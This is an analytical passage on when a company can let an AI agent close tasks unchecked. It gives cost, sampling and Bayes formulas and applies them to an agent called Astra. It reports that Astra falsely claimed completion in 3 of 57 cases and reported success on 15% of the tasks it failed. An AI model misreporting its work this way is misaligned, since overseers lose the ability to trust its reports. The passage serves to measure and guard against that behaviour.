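### When an agent could close its own tasks

A company deciding whether to let an agent close tasks unchecked needs to know how many of the tasks it closes are unfinished. If r is that share, L is the loss from closing an unfinished task and c is the cost of a check that would catch the error, checking isn't worth it when

r × L < c

If a check costs $2 and a false closure costs $100, skipping the check saves money only if fewer than 2% of the agent's completion claims are false. Astra made 3 false claims in 57, or about 5%, which is above that limit. With so few claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%, even if each attempt were independent.

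To show that an agent rarely closes a task it hasn't finished, people have to inspect a random sample of closed tasks. If they check n tasks and find no false closures, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 2% therefore takes about 150 inspections with no false closures. The sample has to be random because checking only suspicious reports would overstate the rate, and checking only routine ones would understate it.

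The result also depends on how hard the tasks are. Let s be the share of tasks the agent really finishes, t the share of those that it reports as finished, and f the share of unfinished tasks that it also reports as finished. The chance that a claim of success is true is

s × t / (s × t + (1 − s) × f)

Astra succeeded at 73% of its robot tasks. It claimed to have finished in 98% of the cases where it had succeeded and 15% of those where it had failed, so 95% of its claims were true. If it succeeded at only 20% of harder tasks and reported in the same way, only 62% of its claims would be true. A company therefore shouldn't let an agent close difficult searches just because it has a good record on price corrections. The company should also repeat the measurement whenever it changes the model, because the typical error can change too. In the telecom test, it moved from the middle of the task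 with GPT-4.1 to the end with GPT-6 Astra.

All of these experiments used tasks with a definite end state that a program or a trained reviewer could check. "Make this codebase better" has no such state, so the company must define "too early" before anyone can measure how often an agent closes such tasks too early. It can have two people separately judge the same sample of closed tasks. If they disagree on one task in ten, more inspections cannot establish that the agent's error rate is below 2%, and a person should keep closing those tasks.
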